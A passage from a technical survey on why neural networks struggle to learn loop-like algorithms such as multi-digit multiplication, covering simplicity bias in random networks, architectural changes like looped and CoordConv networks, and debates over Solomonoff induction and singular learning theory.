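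To compute c₂, the network needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the products in the lower columns for the carry. At the position of b₂, for example, one head in the first layer attends to a₁ and b₁, and another attends to a₀ and b₂. When the network later writes c₂, heads in the second layer attend to this position and a few others. The connections form a shallow tree, so the network replaces the nested loops with parallel work at many positions.

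Two further tests support this account. When Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a factor, the successful network's predictions changed for the digits of the answer that depend on it, while many of the ordinary network's predictions for those digits did not. They could also recover the column total, including the carry, much more accurately from the successful network's internal values than from the ordinary network's.

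They then trained a new network to predict each digit of the answer together with this total for its column. It reached 99% without ever seeing written working. As in the parity experiments, feedback about an intermediate result enabled the network to learn the task. It learned the digits from the ends inwards, with c₅ last.

### Is the distance between digits the obstacle?

Bai and colleagues argue that ordinary training fails because of long-range dependencies. In their view, the network settles into a solution that doesn't use the distant digits it needs to compute the middle of the answer. Later experiments suggest that the failure depends heavily on how the numbers are presented.

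In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit products, without written working or extra targets. Without spaces between the digits, it got 1% of the products right. With a space after each digit, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right. The model again learned the middle digits last, and most of the remaining errors were off by one.

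A possible reason is that the network can use the space before each digit to prepare that digit, whereas without spaces the same position must also represent the previous digit. Satariyan and colleagues found that these spaces hold the carry. For one middle column, replacing the network's values at a single space with those from another multiplication changed the answer to match that multiplication's carry in 84% of cases. But the spaces also give the network more positions to compute with, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. The result without spaces comes from a single run.

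Satariyan and colleagues also used different data from Bai and colleagues, with about twelve times as many examples, and deliberately included many with large numbers of carries. Other changes to training can also help. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) cites a study in which a combination of such changes raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9%. The combination may have included reversing the answer and starting with short numbers.

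Wei argues that the long distances between the factors and some digits of the product come from writing the numbers as a line of digits, not from multiplication itself. On a two-dimensional grid, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. Wei put the product of bit i of one factor and bit j of the other into cell (i, j) and trained a convolutional network with 321 weights to update the grid repeatedly. The partial products move diagonally towards one column, where the carries then spread from cell to cell. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network multiplied all test numbers correctly, including some with 4,096 bits.

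A network that learns one small step and repeats it in a loop can multiply numbers hundreds of times longer than those in training. But Wei supplied much of the algorithm. The grid already contained all the partial products, the network also received the parity of each cell, and during training it was given the correct next state after every step. The network rounded its values to whole numbers after each update, which kept small errors from accumulating. Transformers trained on the same grid learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger grids.

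Other studies have found that networks learn the digits of an answer partly separately, as Marcus's networks did when copying. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports this for multiplying a five-digit number by a one-digit number. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers multiplying 50-digit numbers by a single digit learned the answer's digits from both ends at once, while the school method works only from right to left.

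### Language models that answer at once

Multiplication was a well-known weakness of earlier language models. AIhub's *why chatgpt struggles with math* (2024) reported that GPT-4o had trouble even with four-digit numbers, and that models trained on products of up to nine digits typically failed at ten. Additional training on multiplication helped only partly. Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that levelled off at 95% accuracy.

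Small models still make many mistakes when they have to answer immediately. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five of them on 16,991 products, the largest with factors of three and four digits. The models got between 25% and 61% right. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 93% of the time, compared with 44% for random errors. In the highest columns, most of its wrong digits were off by one. Models from other families did not show the parity effect.

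The way a model represents digits internally could produce such errors. In the network that Bai and colleagues studied, the ten digits lie at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. A small disturbance to this representation could make the network confuse two even digits more easily than an even and an odd one. Nobody has yet shown that Qwen's errors arise this way.

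Larger models do much better, but their accuracy varies. Sato told GPT-5.2 to answer with only the number and found that it was right on every product up to 126 × 126 but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports accuracy on four-digit factors without written steps as 33.2% for GPT-5.2, 71.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 98.5% for GPT-5.5 and 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B.

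Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, estimate the number of digit operations in a multiplication by multiplying the total number of digits in the factors by the number of nonzero digits. For 47 × 36 this gives 4 × 4 = 16, and for two five-digit numbers without zeros it gives 100. The models' accuracy fell steeply as this estimate grew and was often close to zero above 100. The basic pattern was the same when the numbers were shown as images or read aloud, although the models could nearly always identify the digits correctly.

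### Written steps and calculators

Models do far better when they can write out their work. In *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved all 35 problems, including five attempts at 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model had passed that hardest case in May 2025, but those failures are not reliable because the program that checked the answers had rounded the correct result. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in language models' abilities since GPT-4 to written reasoning, and less to better reasoning in a single pass.

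Each written step has to be small enough for the model to carry out. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a very small model split 983 × 43 into six products and computed all of them correctly: 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It then had to add them in one step and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. The model scored 0% on multiplications of this kind because the training format left out the running sum.

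A model that can work through the steps must also write them out. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on examples of which only a fraction, such as 10% or 25%, included the working. When such a model always output the most likely next symbol, it skipped the working and got almost every product wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then raised accuracy to 100%. In some runs, random sampling had already produced correct answers about as often as the working appeared in the training data, so the model could multiply before reinforcement learning trained it to write out the working consistently.

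A calculator or a short program avoids the problem almost entirely, since the loop then runs outside the network. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code, but it still made some mistakes because it did not use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. Sato also warns that a model with a calculator may multiply small numbers without using it and get the wrong answer.

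## How a change of architecture changes which functions are easy

Researchers can change the network itself instead of giving it a calculator to run the loop. They can change its activation function, the connections between its layers, or the number of times it runs those layers. Each change makes some functions easier to learn and others harder. Part of this effect appears before training, in the functions the network computes with random weights.

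### Counting functions in random networks

To estimate the prior P(f), Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings for their network with seven input bits, counted how often each function occurred, and ranked the functions from most to least common. The function at rank r had a probability close to

P = 1/(r · ln N),

where N = 2¹²⁸ is the number of possible functions. Since ln N is about 89, the most common function appears in about 1% of draws and the thousandth in about one draw in 89,000. For the last function the formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, so the probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude. However, a sample of 10¹⁰ cannot measure probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰, so some 30 of these orders are an extrapolation.

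All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. Whether the weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution made little difference, but the number of layers mattered. Going from no hidden layers to two made complex functions more common, because the network could express more of them. Increasing the number to five and then eight made simple functions more common again.

Counting repeats doesn't work for networks that classify photographs, because no labelling of a thousand pictures comes up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead calculated the probabilities of labellings for a four-layer convolutional network, using an approximation that treats its layers as infinitely wide. The more probable labellings were again simpler, in the sense that fewer pictures had a close neighbour with a different label.

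### Why a single unit favours one-sided functions

Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that for a single unit with random weights and no added constant, all values of t are equally likely, where t is the number of inputs on which the unit outputs 1. The proof is short: if we draw the sizes of the weights first and their signs second, each choice of signs gives a different t.

To see why, let D be the combined size of the negative weights. Flipping every input bit that has a negative weight turns the weighted sum into a total of some of the sizes, minus D. So t is the number of subsets of the sizes whose total exceeds D. D is itself one of the 2ⁿ subset totals, which are almost certainly all different, so each choice of signs puts D at a different place in their order. For example, the sizes 1 and 2 give the totals 0, 1, 2 and 3. If only the weight of size 2 is negative, D is 2 and one total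 exceeds it, so t = 1. We can check this directly, since the weights 1 and −2 give a positive sum only for the input 10.

With seven bits, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 1/128. The seven functions with t = 1 have a total probability of 1/128, so each averages 1/896. A great many functions share the same total for t = 64, but unequally, and the seven most common each copy one input bit to the output.

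Adding a constant strengthens the preference for one-sided functions. If the constant is large compared with the weights, it determines the output for every input, and each of the two constant functions accounts for almost half of the draws. Extra ReLU layers have a similar effect, as Mingard and colleagues proved for very wide networks.

The encoding of the input bits also matters. If they are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, flipping every bit flips the sign of the weighted sum. A single unit without a bias term then outputs 1 on exactly half of all inputs, so it never computes a constant function. Adding layers restores the usual preference for constant or nearly constant functions.

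### Equally short formulas, unequal probabilities

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) studies a network simple enough to show why some simple functions fall far below the simplicity-bias bound. Every weight into a hidden unit is 1, 0 or −1. The unit outputs 1 only if every bit with weight 1 is on and every bit with weight −1 is off, and it ignores bits with weight 0. The output unit combines the hidden units with OR and, in half of the draws, negates the result. The network is thus a logical formula, and the length of the shortest formula for a function f is the smallest number of nonzero first-layer weights needed to compute f.

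In a network with four input bits and eight hidden units, "x₁ XOR x₂" and "all four bits are on" both have formulas of length four. XOR is (x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁). Each hidden unit has 3⁴ = 81 possible weight settings. To compute XOR, the units may respond only to strings where x₁ and x₂ differ or, if the output is negated, only to strings where they agree. Just 19 settings qualify in either case, including the all-zero setting, which doesn't affect the output, so all eight units qualify in about one draw in 100,000.

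For "all four bits are on", a network with a negated output needs units that stay off for 1111. 66 of the 81 settings do, so all eight units qualify in about a fifth of the draws with a negated output. At least one unit must also turn on for each remaining string, so these figures are only upper limits on the probabilities. The difference arises because a random unit often stays off for one particular string, but seldom for every string in a particular half of them.

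In 10⁸ draws with four bits, Mingard found that parities were much rarer than other functions with equally short formulas, and 631 of the 65,536 possible functions never appeared. The gap widens quickly with the number of bits, n. If P(f) is the probability of drawing the function f, then up to constant factors −log₂ P(f) grows as n·2ⁿ⁻¹ for the parity of all n bits, but only as (4/3)ⁿ for a function that outputs 1 on a single string. For seven bits, these expressions equal 448 and about 7.5.

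Mingard then trained networks of this kind on seven-bit functions, using a random search over the weights that mimics sampling from P(f). The networks eventually learned parities of up to four bits. They never did better than chance on parities with six or seven relevant bits, and on the full parity they did worse with more data.

This odd result comes from the language of formulas. Flipping any bit of a string reverses its parity, so neighbouring strings, which differ in one bit, have opposite labels. Suppose a string is missing from the training data but all its neighbours are present. If the neighbours have the label 1, dropping one condition from a neighbour's clause shortens the formula and makes it output 1 for the missing string too. If the neighbours have the label 0, the formula is shorter without a clause for the missing string, so it outputs 0. The shorter formula is wrong in both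 cases, and with more data, more of the unseen strings have all their neighbours in the training set. A learner that strongly prefers short descriptions can therefore fail to learn a function that a one-line program computes, if it writes its descriptions in an unsuitable language.

### The components that keep random networks simple

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested which components produce the preference for simple functions. They evaluated random networks on a grid of two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. A simple function gives a smooth picture and a complex one looks like noise. Their main measure of complexity was the average frequency of the waves that make up the picture. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on Lempel–Ziv compression, largely agreed with it.

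| Component | Complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at every depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smooth relatives of ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections | very low at every depth |
| Layer normalisation | no longer depends on weight size |
| Multiplying the outputs of units | higher, even with ReLU |
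| More units per layer | unchanged |

Larger weights mostly stretch the output of a ReLU network without changing its shape, because ReLU(6z) = 6·ReLU(z). With tanh, larger weights push the units towards the flat ends of the curve, so each unit acts almost like a step function. Several layers of these steps cut the input space into many small pieces.

The preference for simple functions comes from particular design choices, and a network can lack it. Teney and colleagues built one whose hidden units are fixed sine waves of all frequencies. The output unit mixes these waves with random weights, and the resulting functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it generalises too badly to be of practical use.

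Transformers show similar effects. An untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, writes fairly repetitive sequences. Replacing its GELU activation functions with ReLU made the sequences more repetitive, while using tanh or sine made them less so.

These measurements concern smoothness more than program length. For example, a regular wave of very high frequency has a short formula but counts as complex on the main measure.

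### Weakening the preference on purpose

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether the preference for simple functions is what makes networks generalise. They used tanh networks, in which the strength of this preference depends on the size of the weights. With ReLU it hardly does, so earlier studies could not vary the preference much.

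Their networks had seven input bits and ten layers of 40 tanh units. They increased σ, the standard deviation that sets the size of the random weights, from 1 to 8. Large values of σ put the network into a chaotic regime, in which a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer. They drew random weights 10⁸ times for each setting, and the preference for simple functions weakened as σ increased.

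They then trained the networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, the network with σ = 8 made many more errors than the one with σ = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. Across 1,000 runs per target, the network with σ = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the one with σ = 8 usually learned more complex ones.

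Even with σ = 8, random weights strongly favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest ones are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that they are still more probable in total. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability P(f) of a single function falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If P(f) falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total grows as 2^(0.2K), and the functions of complexity 100 are together about a million times as probable as those of complexity 0.

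The measured totals fit this account. They were nearly flat for σ = 1 and concentrated on complex functions for σ = 8. In a test with 100 training examples, every solution among 10,000 samples had a complexity of about 70 or more for σ = 8, and about 70 or less for σ = 1.

Larger starting weights also change how gradient descent moves, which could also explain the worse generalisation. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome of training without training any networks. They multiplied the total prior probability at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training data. These predictions matched the main trends in what the trained networks learned, for both values of σ and for three targets, which makes the prior the likely cause. For handwritten digits and small photographs, errors also increased with σ and with the number of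 tanh layers.

### When smoothness is a handicap

Changing the architecture makes little difference on some data. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional ReLU network and a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer to sort 10,000 images into two groups. On photographs, the convolutional network had an error of 32.0% and the fully connected network had an error of 34.1%. On handwritten digits, the errors were 2.3% and 3.1%.

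The differences are much larger when the target changes rapidly. In one experiment from *Neural Redshift*, the input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depends on whether their sum's remainder after division by M is at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the label changes as the sum grows. ReLU networks fitted the training data for M = 10, 7 and 4, but generalised only for M = 10.

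Some networks with other activation functions generalised for all three values, but only with a suitable multiplier in front of each activation, which has the same effect as larger weights. The best multiplier increased as M fell. Some activation functions failed with every multiplier, so the right level of complexity may be necessary for generalisation but is not sufficient.

The choice of activation also determines which of two rules a network learns when both fit the training data equally well. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits beside a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour indicated the answer. With small multipliers, the networks relied on the colour, which is the simpler clue. They recognised the digits best with intermediate multipliers and less well with larger ones.

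Teney and colleagues tested whether a network's preference for simple functions comes from its starting weights rather than its architecture. They began training a network with this preference from weights that already computed a complex function, and training still did not lead to complex solutions.

### Activation functions learned from data

The researchers in these experiments chose the activation functions by hand, but Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, let training choose them. They used curves made of short straight pieces in place of the GELU function in a transformer's MLPs and the exponential function that attention uses to compare positions.

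In the method's first stage, eight networks with different starting weights train together and share the same curves. The weights train on one part of the data and the curves on another, which keeps the curves from adapting to one set of weights. In the second stage, the curves stay fixed and a new network trains from scratch, so any improvement must come from the shape of the curves.

The new networks learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, such as (2 − (6 − 1)) × 3 modulo 7, two to three times as fast as a standard transformer trained at the highest stable learning rate. Their results also varied less between runs. On the nested arithmetic, the standard transformer fitted the training data perfectly but made errors on new examples, and the learned curves removed this gap between training and test accuracy.

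The same study tested copying, which a program can do for any length in one line. Training used sequences of 2 to 10 symbols, and the final test used 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely on lengths it had not seen. ALiBi, which represents positions by making attention weaken with distance, helped on slightly longer sequences, and learned curves extended the gain somewhat further. The comparison slightly favours the learned curves, because the first stage adjusted them on sequences of up to 15 symbols. Accuracy on the longest sequences was still imperfect.

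The gains rarely carried over from one algorithmic task to another. Activation functions learned for addition also helped with adding reversed numbers, but many other combinations of function and task did worse than the standard transformer. So there may be no single activation function that makes all short programs easy.

Learned curves helped less on ordinary text and computer code. On simple children's stories, they raised the accuracy of predicting the next token by less than one percentage point at most of the network sizes tested, and by no more than 2.4 points at any size. These small gains transferred between data sets. Standard transformers thus seem close to a good design for language but further from one for arithmetic, at least at the small scale of these experiments.

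### Units built for arithmetic

A designer who knows which operation a task needs can build it into the units. Ordinary ReLU networks, for example, have trouble with multiplication outside their training range. Along any straight line through the input space, a ReLU network's output is linear past some point. A network that has learned x·y for numbers up to 10 will therefore be far off for numbers in the thousands.

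*Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy. For addition and subtraction, each weight is tanh(a)·sigmoid(b), where training adjusts a and b. This product levels off at −1, 0 and 1, so training tends to produce a unit that subtracts, ignores or adds each input. A unit with two inputs and both weights at 1 correctly adds numbers of any size. For multiplication, a second unit adds the logarithms of its inputs and takes the exponential of the sum. A learned gate chooses between the two units.

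The logarithms also cause problems because they change very steeply near zero and require positive numbers, so the multiplication unit drops the signs of its inputs. *Neural Arithmetic Units* (Madsen and Johansen, 2020) avoids logarithms by multiplying factors of the form w·x + 1 − w. If w is 1, the factor is x, and if w is 0, the factor is 1 and leaves the product unchanged.

Units like these help when the network finds the arithmetic hard. In the Collatz experiments, the networks mostly did the right arithmetic but repeated it the wrong number of times, which a better multiplication unit would not correct.

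### Running the same layers for longer

A loop lets a network take more steps on a larger problem. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) tested this with convolutional networks that repeat one block of layers. The networks trained on easy problems with a fixed number of repetitions, then ran more repetitions on harder ones. The tasks were mazes, chess puzzles and prefix sums, where the output at each position is the parity of all the bits up to that point.

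The networks solved more of the hard problems when they ran for longer, without new weights or further training. They also did better than feed-forward networks of similar depth, often by a wide margin. A feed-forward network cannot benefit from running longer, because each layer has learned a different operation and repeating one makes no sense. Prefix sums and mazes also need the extra repetitions, because each pass of a convolutional block moves information only a fixed distance.

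These early networks handled strings of up to 48 bits. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022) introduced two changes that let networks trained on 32-bit strings compute prefix sums for 512-bit strings, and networks trained on 9 by 9 mazes solve 59 by 59 mazes.

The first change, called recall, gives the block the original problem again at every repetition, so errors in the intermediate state cannot erase the problem. Without recall, the networks solved at most a few of the 512-bit examples and could not solve the large mazes.

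The second change is a different training procedure, which *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes. The block runs for n repetitions without gradient calculation, then for k more with it. Training combines the resulting loss with the ordinary loss, which is computed after the full number of repetitions. This teaches the block to improve a half-finished state, however many repetitions came before it. On prefix sums, networks with recall reached the same accuracy without this procedure, but they took about twice as many repetitions.

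Success on larger problems of the same kind doesn't prove that a network has learned a general algorithm. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) varied the mazes in ways other than size. One looped network behaved much like dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends one after another until only the solution remains. The network solved mazes without closed loops but failed on mazes with them. Dead-end filling fails on those too, because a closed loop has no dead end to start from. But the network also failed when the starting point was not a dead end, which dead-end filling handles without difficulty. There was no clear evidence that the other models followed any algorithm.

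The same study examined the network's internal state over many repetitions. In some networks, the state settled down once the network had found the answer. Such settling is a common explanation for extrapolation, since further repetitions then do no harm. Other networks showed more complicated behaviour.

More recent looped networks for cellular automata and multiplication had equally mixed results. Kavuncu and Hafez's transformer and Wei's grid network worked far beyond their training lengths. However, Kavuncu and Hafez had matched the number of repetitions to the number of steps, and Wei had supplied the correct state after every step in training. The models in Shakhvalieva and colleagues' Game of Life tests had to work out both the step and when to stop, and even the best was often wrong.

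### Weight sharing and position

Convolutional networks could copy unseen digits because copying follows the same rule at every position. Sharing weights across positions is a disadvantage when the answer depends on the position. In *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) gave networks two coordinates, x and y, and trained them to draw a picture in which only the pixel at that position was on. A program can do this in one line, but ordinary convolutional networks learned it slowly and generalised poorly to coordinates missing from the training data.

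If x and y are written at every position of the grid before the convolution, all positions contain the same two numbers and use the same weights, so they all compute the same output. The result can differ only at the edges, where some neighbours are missing. Networks that enlarge a small picture in several stages can tell positions apart, but they have to build up each location indirectly.

The repair, CoordConv, gives every position two more inputs, its own column i and row j. The required output is then

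ReLU(1 − |i − x| − |j − y|),

which is 1 at the right pixel and 0 everywhere else. Each absolute value takes two ReLU units, so four hidden units and one output unit with 25 parameters in total suffice for a picture of any size. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, CoordConv networks generalised perfectly and learned 150 times as fast as ordinary convolutional networks, with between a tenth and a hundredth of the parameters.

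A fully connected network has the opposite problem. It has separate weights for every pixel, so it can distinguish them all, but it learns to keep a pixel off if that pixel was never on during training, as happens with the last digit in Marcus's copying task. CoordConv still shares its weights across positions, and training determines how much position matters. If the weights on i and j go to zero, the layer becomes an ordinary convolution.

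## Whether deep learning favours short programs

Every architecture makes some functions easy to learn and others hard. Some researchers nevertheless think a single preference for short programs explains why deep learning works. They think trained networks approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s and that favours short programs. Taken at face value, this implies that a network should easily learn any function a short loop computes.

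### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction treats every program as a hypothesis and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^−L. It discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions. If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both fit the data, the shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much weight. No computer can carry out the full method, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, some of which never stop.

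*From SLT to AIT*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes a finite version in which the preference for short programs arises by itself. Suppose every string of 100 bits is equally likely to be the program. If a program needs only its first 20 bits, the other 80 can take any values, so 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings do the same thing. Their share is 2⁻²⁰, the same weight as before.

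Suppose the method's programs output probabilities, and one program of L bits predicts the data well. That program starts with at least 2^−L of the total weight, and Bayes' rule doubles its share each time the combined vote gives the actual outcome only half the probability that the program gave it. The share can't exceed 1, so the vote can fall behind the program by at most L such halvings in total, however much data there is and even if later data look quite different from earlier data.

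### The case for the comparison

In a neural network, weights that have no effect can act like the 80 unused bits. A simple function leaves many weights free to take almost any value, so random weights produce it more often. *Proof idea* argues from this that Bayesian learning on a suitable network, which considers all weight settings at once, would be a form of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length, running time and memory. It then argues that ordinary training would be an approximation of Bayesian learning that takes less computation.

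This version of the claim applies to recurrent networks and to transformers that read back their own output. *Proof idea* suggests that an MLP's preference is closer to one for small circuits than for short programs, so the claim does not predict that a feed-forward network will learn long loops.

*Deep learning as program synthesis* makes the broader claim that training searches for simple programs built from reusable parts. One of its main examples is a transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers modulo 113, using only some of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised its training pairs and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps.

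By then it had learned a method based on trigonometry. It represents a number a by the angles 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, and adds numbers by adding their angles. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of 2πk(a + b − c)/113. The cosine is 1 for every k if c is correct, while for wrong answers the cosines for different k tend to cancel.

This example shows that gradient descent can replace a lookup table with a compact method. But the method fits in one pass and needs no loop, so the example is equally good evidence for a preference for small circuits. The essay's definition of programs also fits this reading, since it describes them as combinations of pieces that each take only a few inputs, and the essay notes that this leads to Boolean circuits. The essay also concedes that such examples don't establish a consistent bias towards simplicity.

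Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose that transformers come closer to Solomonoff induction than any other existing method of predicting sequences. They point out that recurrent networks and transformers can simulate any Turing machine, and that a recurrent network needs only 1,058 units to simulate a universal one. They also suggest that averaging the weights of many such networks might combine the predictions of their programs. But averaging weights does not in general average what networks compute. A network that outputs a·w·x returns x both when a = w = 1 and when a = w = −1, but averaging these settings gives a = w = 0, so the averaged network always returns 0.

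Young and Witbrock also collect evidence against their hypothesis. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs. Transformers were often the best models on sequences up to the training length and often the worst on longer ones, though Young and Witbrock think the way the transformers represented positions may explain this. Another study found that transformers generalise worse on tasks that need more powerful kinds of memory.

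As a fallback, Young and Witbrock suggest that a transformer may resemble a weighted mixture of simpler machines, such as finite-state machines. This fits the shortcuts that transformers learn for tracking state, but not their trouble with parity, because a finite-state machine for parity needs only two states and so is one of the simplest in the mixture.

Oxford Physics gives a more general argument that a network that generalises must have a strong bias against complex functions, because most functions that fit a training set are highly complex. The argument is sound, but this bias does not make every short program likely.

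### The exchange about blind spots

This gap came up in an online discussion of the research on P(f), under a post by Joar Skalse, one of the researchers. One commenter suggested that a feed-forward network might be unable to find an algorithm that repeats the same procedure many times, even if the network is large enough to contain it. Another agreed and described the example as a function with low Kolmogorov complexity but large circuit size.

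Skalse said that some functions with short programs do not have a large P(f), and gave copying a bit string and recognising palindromes as examples. According to Skalse, a fully connected network has no simple way to represent the rule that each output equals the input in the same position.

These counterexamples differ from the commenter's because copying needs no gates, but a network with random weights can still be very unlikely to copy its input. For example, a layer might have seven units without bias terms, each outputting 1 if its weighted sum is positive, with every weight drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. A unit copies its own bit only if its weight on that bit is positive, the other six are negative, and the positive weight is larger than the combined size of the others. The signs are right with probability 1/2⁷ and the sizes with probability 1/7!, so a unit copies its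 bit with probability 1/645,120. The probability that all seven units do so is about 2 × 10⁻⁴¹.

A convolutional layer that applies the same three weights at every position copies strings of any length with probability 1/48. Copying is the same program in a plain layer, but there the rule has to come out right separately for every bit. Even so, copying is far from the plain layer's least likely function. If all 2⁸⁹⁶ functions from seven bits to seven bits were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10⁻²⁷⁰.

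A function with a small circuit can therefore have a low P(f), even if the circuit is not an unrolled loop. Networks can still learn functions with a low P(f). For example, a plain layer easily learns to copy when every bit varies in the training data.

### Rival measures of simplicity

Researchers have proposed several measures of what networks prefer, if it isn't simply short programs. These measures give clearly different results for a loop.

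| Measure | What makes a function simple | A million rounds of `step` | Parity of 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | a short program | barely more complex than one round | simple |
| Circuit size | few gates | up to a million times one round, less with a shortcut | simple: 99 XOR gates |
| Length of the shortest OR-of-ANDs formula | few conditions | usually far longer than the circuit | about 6 × 10³¹ conditions |
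| Smoothness | similar inputs give similar outputs | depends on the final function, not on the rounds | as rough as possible |
| Learning coefficient | weights need little precision | depends on the architecture | depends on the architecture |

A formula of this kind is often much longer than an equivalent circuit because it cannot reuse intermediate results.

Several commenters on Skalse's post thought that networks prefer smooth functions. This would help a network fill in values between training examples, but not necessarily with other kinds of prediction. One critic added that any method that treats its inputs as points in space, even a linear classifier, will seem to prefer simple functions by the measures used in these studies. If so, these studies would provide little evidence about neural networks in particular.

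Skalse replied that most measures of complexity give roughly the same results for most functions, so a bias that appears under several of them is probably real. This is reasonable for typical functions, but the measures give different results for loops. Smoothness also doesn't always predict what networks learn easily. As Skalse pointed out, copying is very smooth, yet plain networks fail Marcus's version of it.

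Elsewhere Skalse guessed that fully connected networks favour functions with small Boolean circuits, or something close to that. Parity fits this guess poorly, because its circuit is small but standard training fails to learn it. Circuit size may be a better guide to which functions are likely before training than to which ones training can find. Even before training, it is a doubtful guide for parity, which was unusually rare in Mingard's random formula networks.

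### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies Bayesian learning in models where many different weight settings compute the same function. It measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. Near a best setting, the share of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

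For example, if the loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. Halving ε then takes half a bit of extra precision. If the loss is w⁴, the curve is flatter near its minimum, so λ is 1/4 and halving ε takes a quarter of a bit. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. With enough data, Bayesian learning favours settings with a low λ among those that fit equally well.

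To compute a loop, an unrolled network needs precise weights in every copy of the step, so λ can grow with the number of copies. A looped network reuses one set of weights in every round, so λ need not grow with the number of rounds.

However, the weights may need more precision if errors build up. In the looped tent map, each round roughly doubles an earlier error, so 20 rounds require about 20 extra binary digits in every weight that matters. Program length doesn't measure this extra precision, and neither does λ, which describes only how the share shrinks as ε goes to zero. If each step rounds its result to 0 or 1, as a running parity can, the rounding removes small errors and the weights don't need the extra digits.

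In a reply to *Proof idea*, a researcher in singular learning theory pointed out that a program that corrects its own errors tolerates more changes to its code, so its λ can be lower than its length suggests. The researcher concluded that program length gives at best an upper limit on λ. *Proof idea*'s author accepted that calling λ a form of Kolmogorov complexity was somewhat misleading.

Skalse has argued that this theory does not explain why networks generalise. The counterexample is a learning machine with 15 parameters that computes polynomials of degree up to four. The parameters are arranged so that more changes to them leave x⁴ unchanged than x², which gives x⁴ a lower λ. The machine satisfies the theory's assumptions but favours the more complex function. On this view, the theory proves that a machine does well on problems that match its built-in biases. Whether those biases suit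 real problems depends on the architecture.

One reply was that if networks prefer functions with a low λ, a theory of deep learning should use λ as its measure. Skalse answered that the same function can have a low λ in one architecture and a high one in another. Others called the polynomial example pathological and expected λ to track Kolmogorov complexity fairly well in real networks. Skalse agreed, but said this has to be an additional assumption. A defender of the theory thought its main value for now was in explaining sudden changes during training, rather than generalisation.

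### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and defenders of the Solomonoff claim often answer that the choice matters only up to a constant. Between two universal machines, A and B, this is true. Let c be the length of an interpreter for A's programs that runs on B. Then

K_B(f) ≤ K_A(f) + c,

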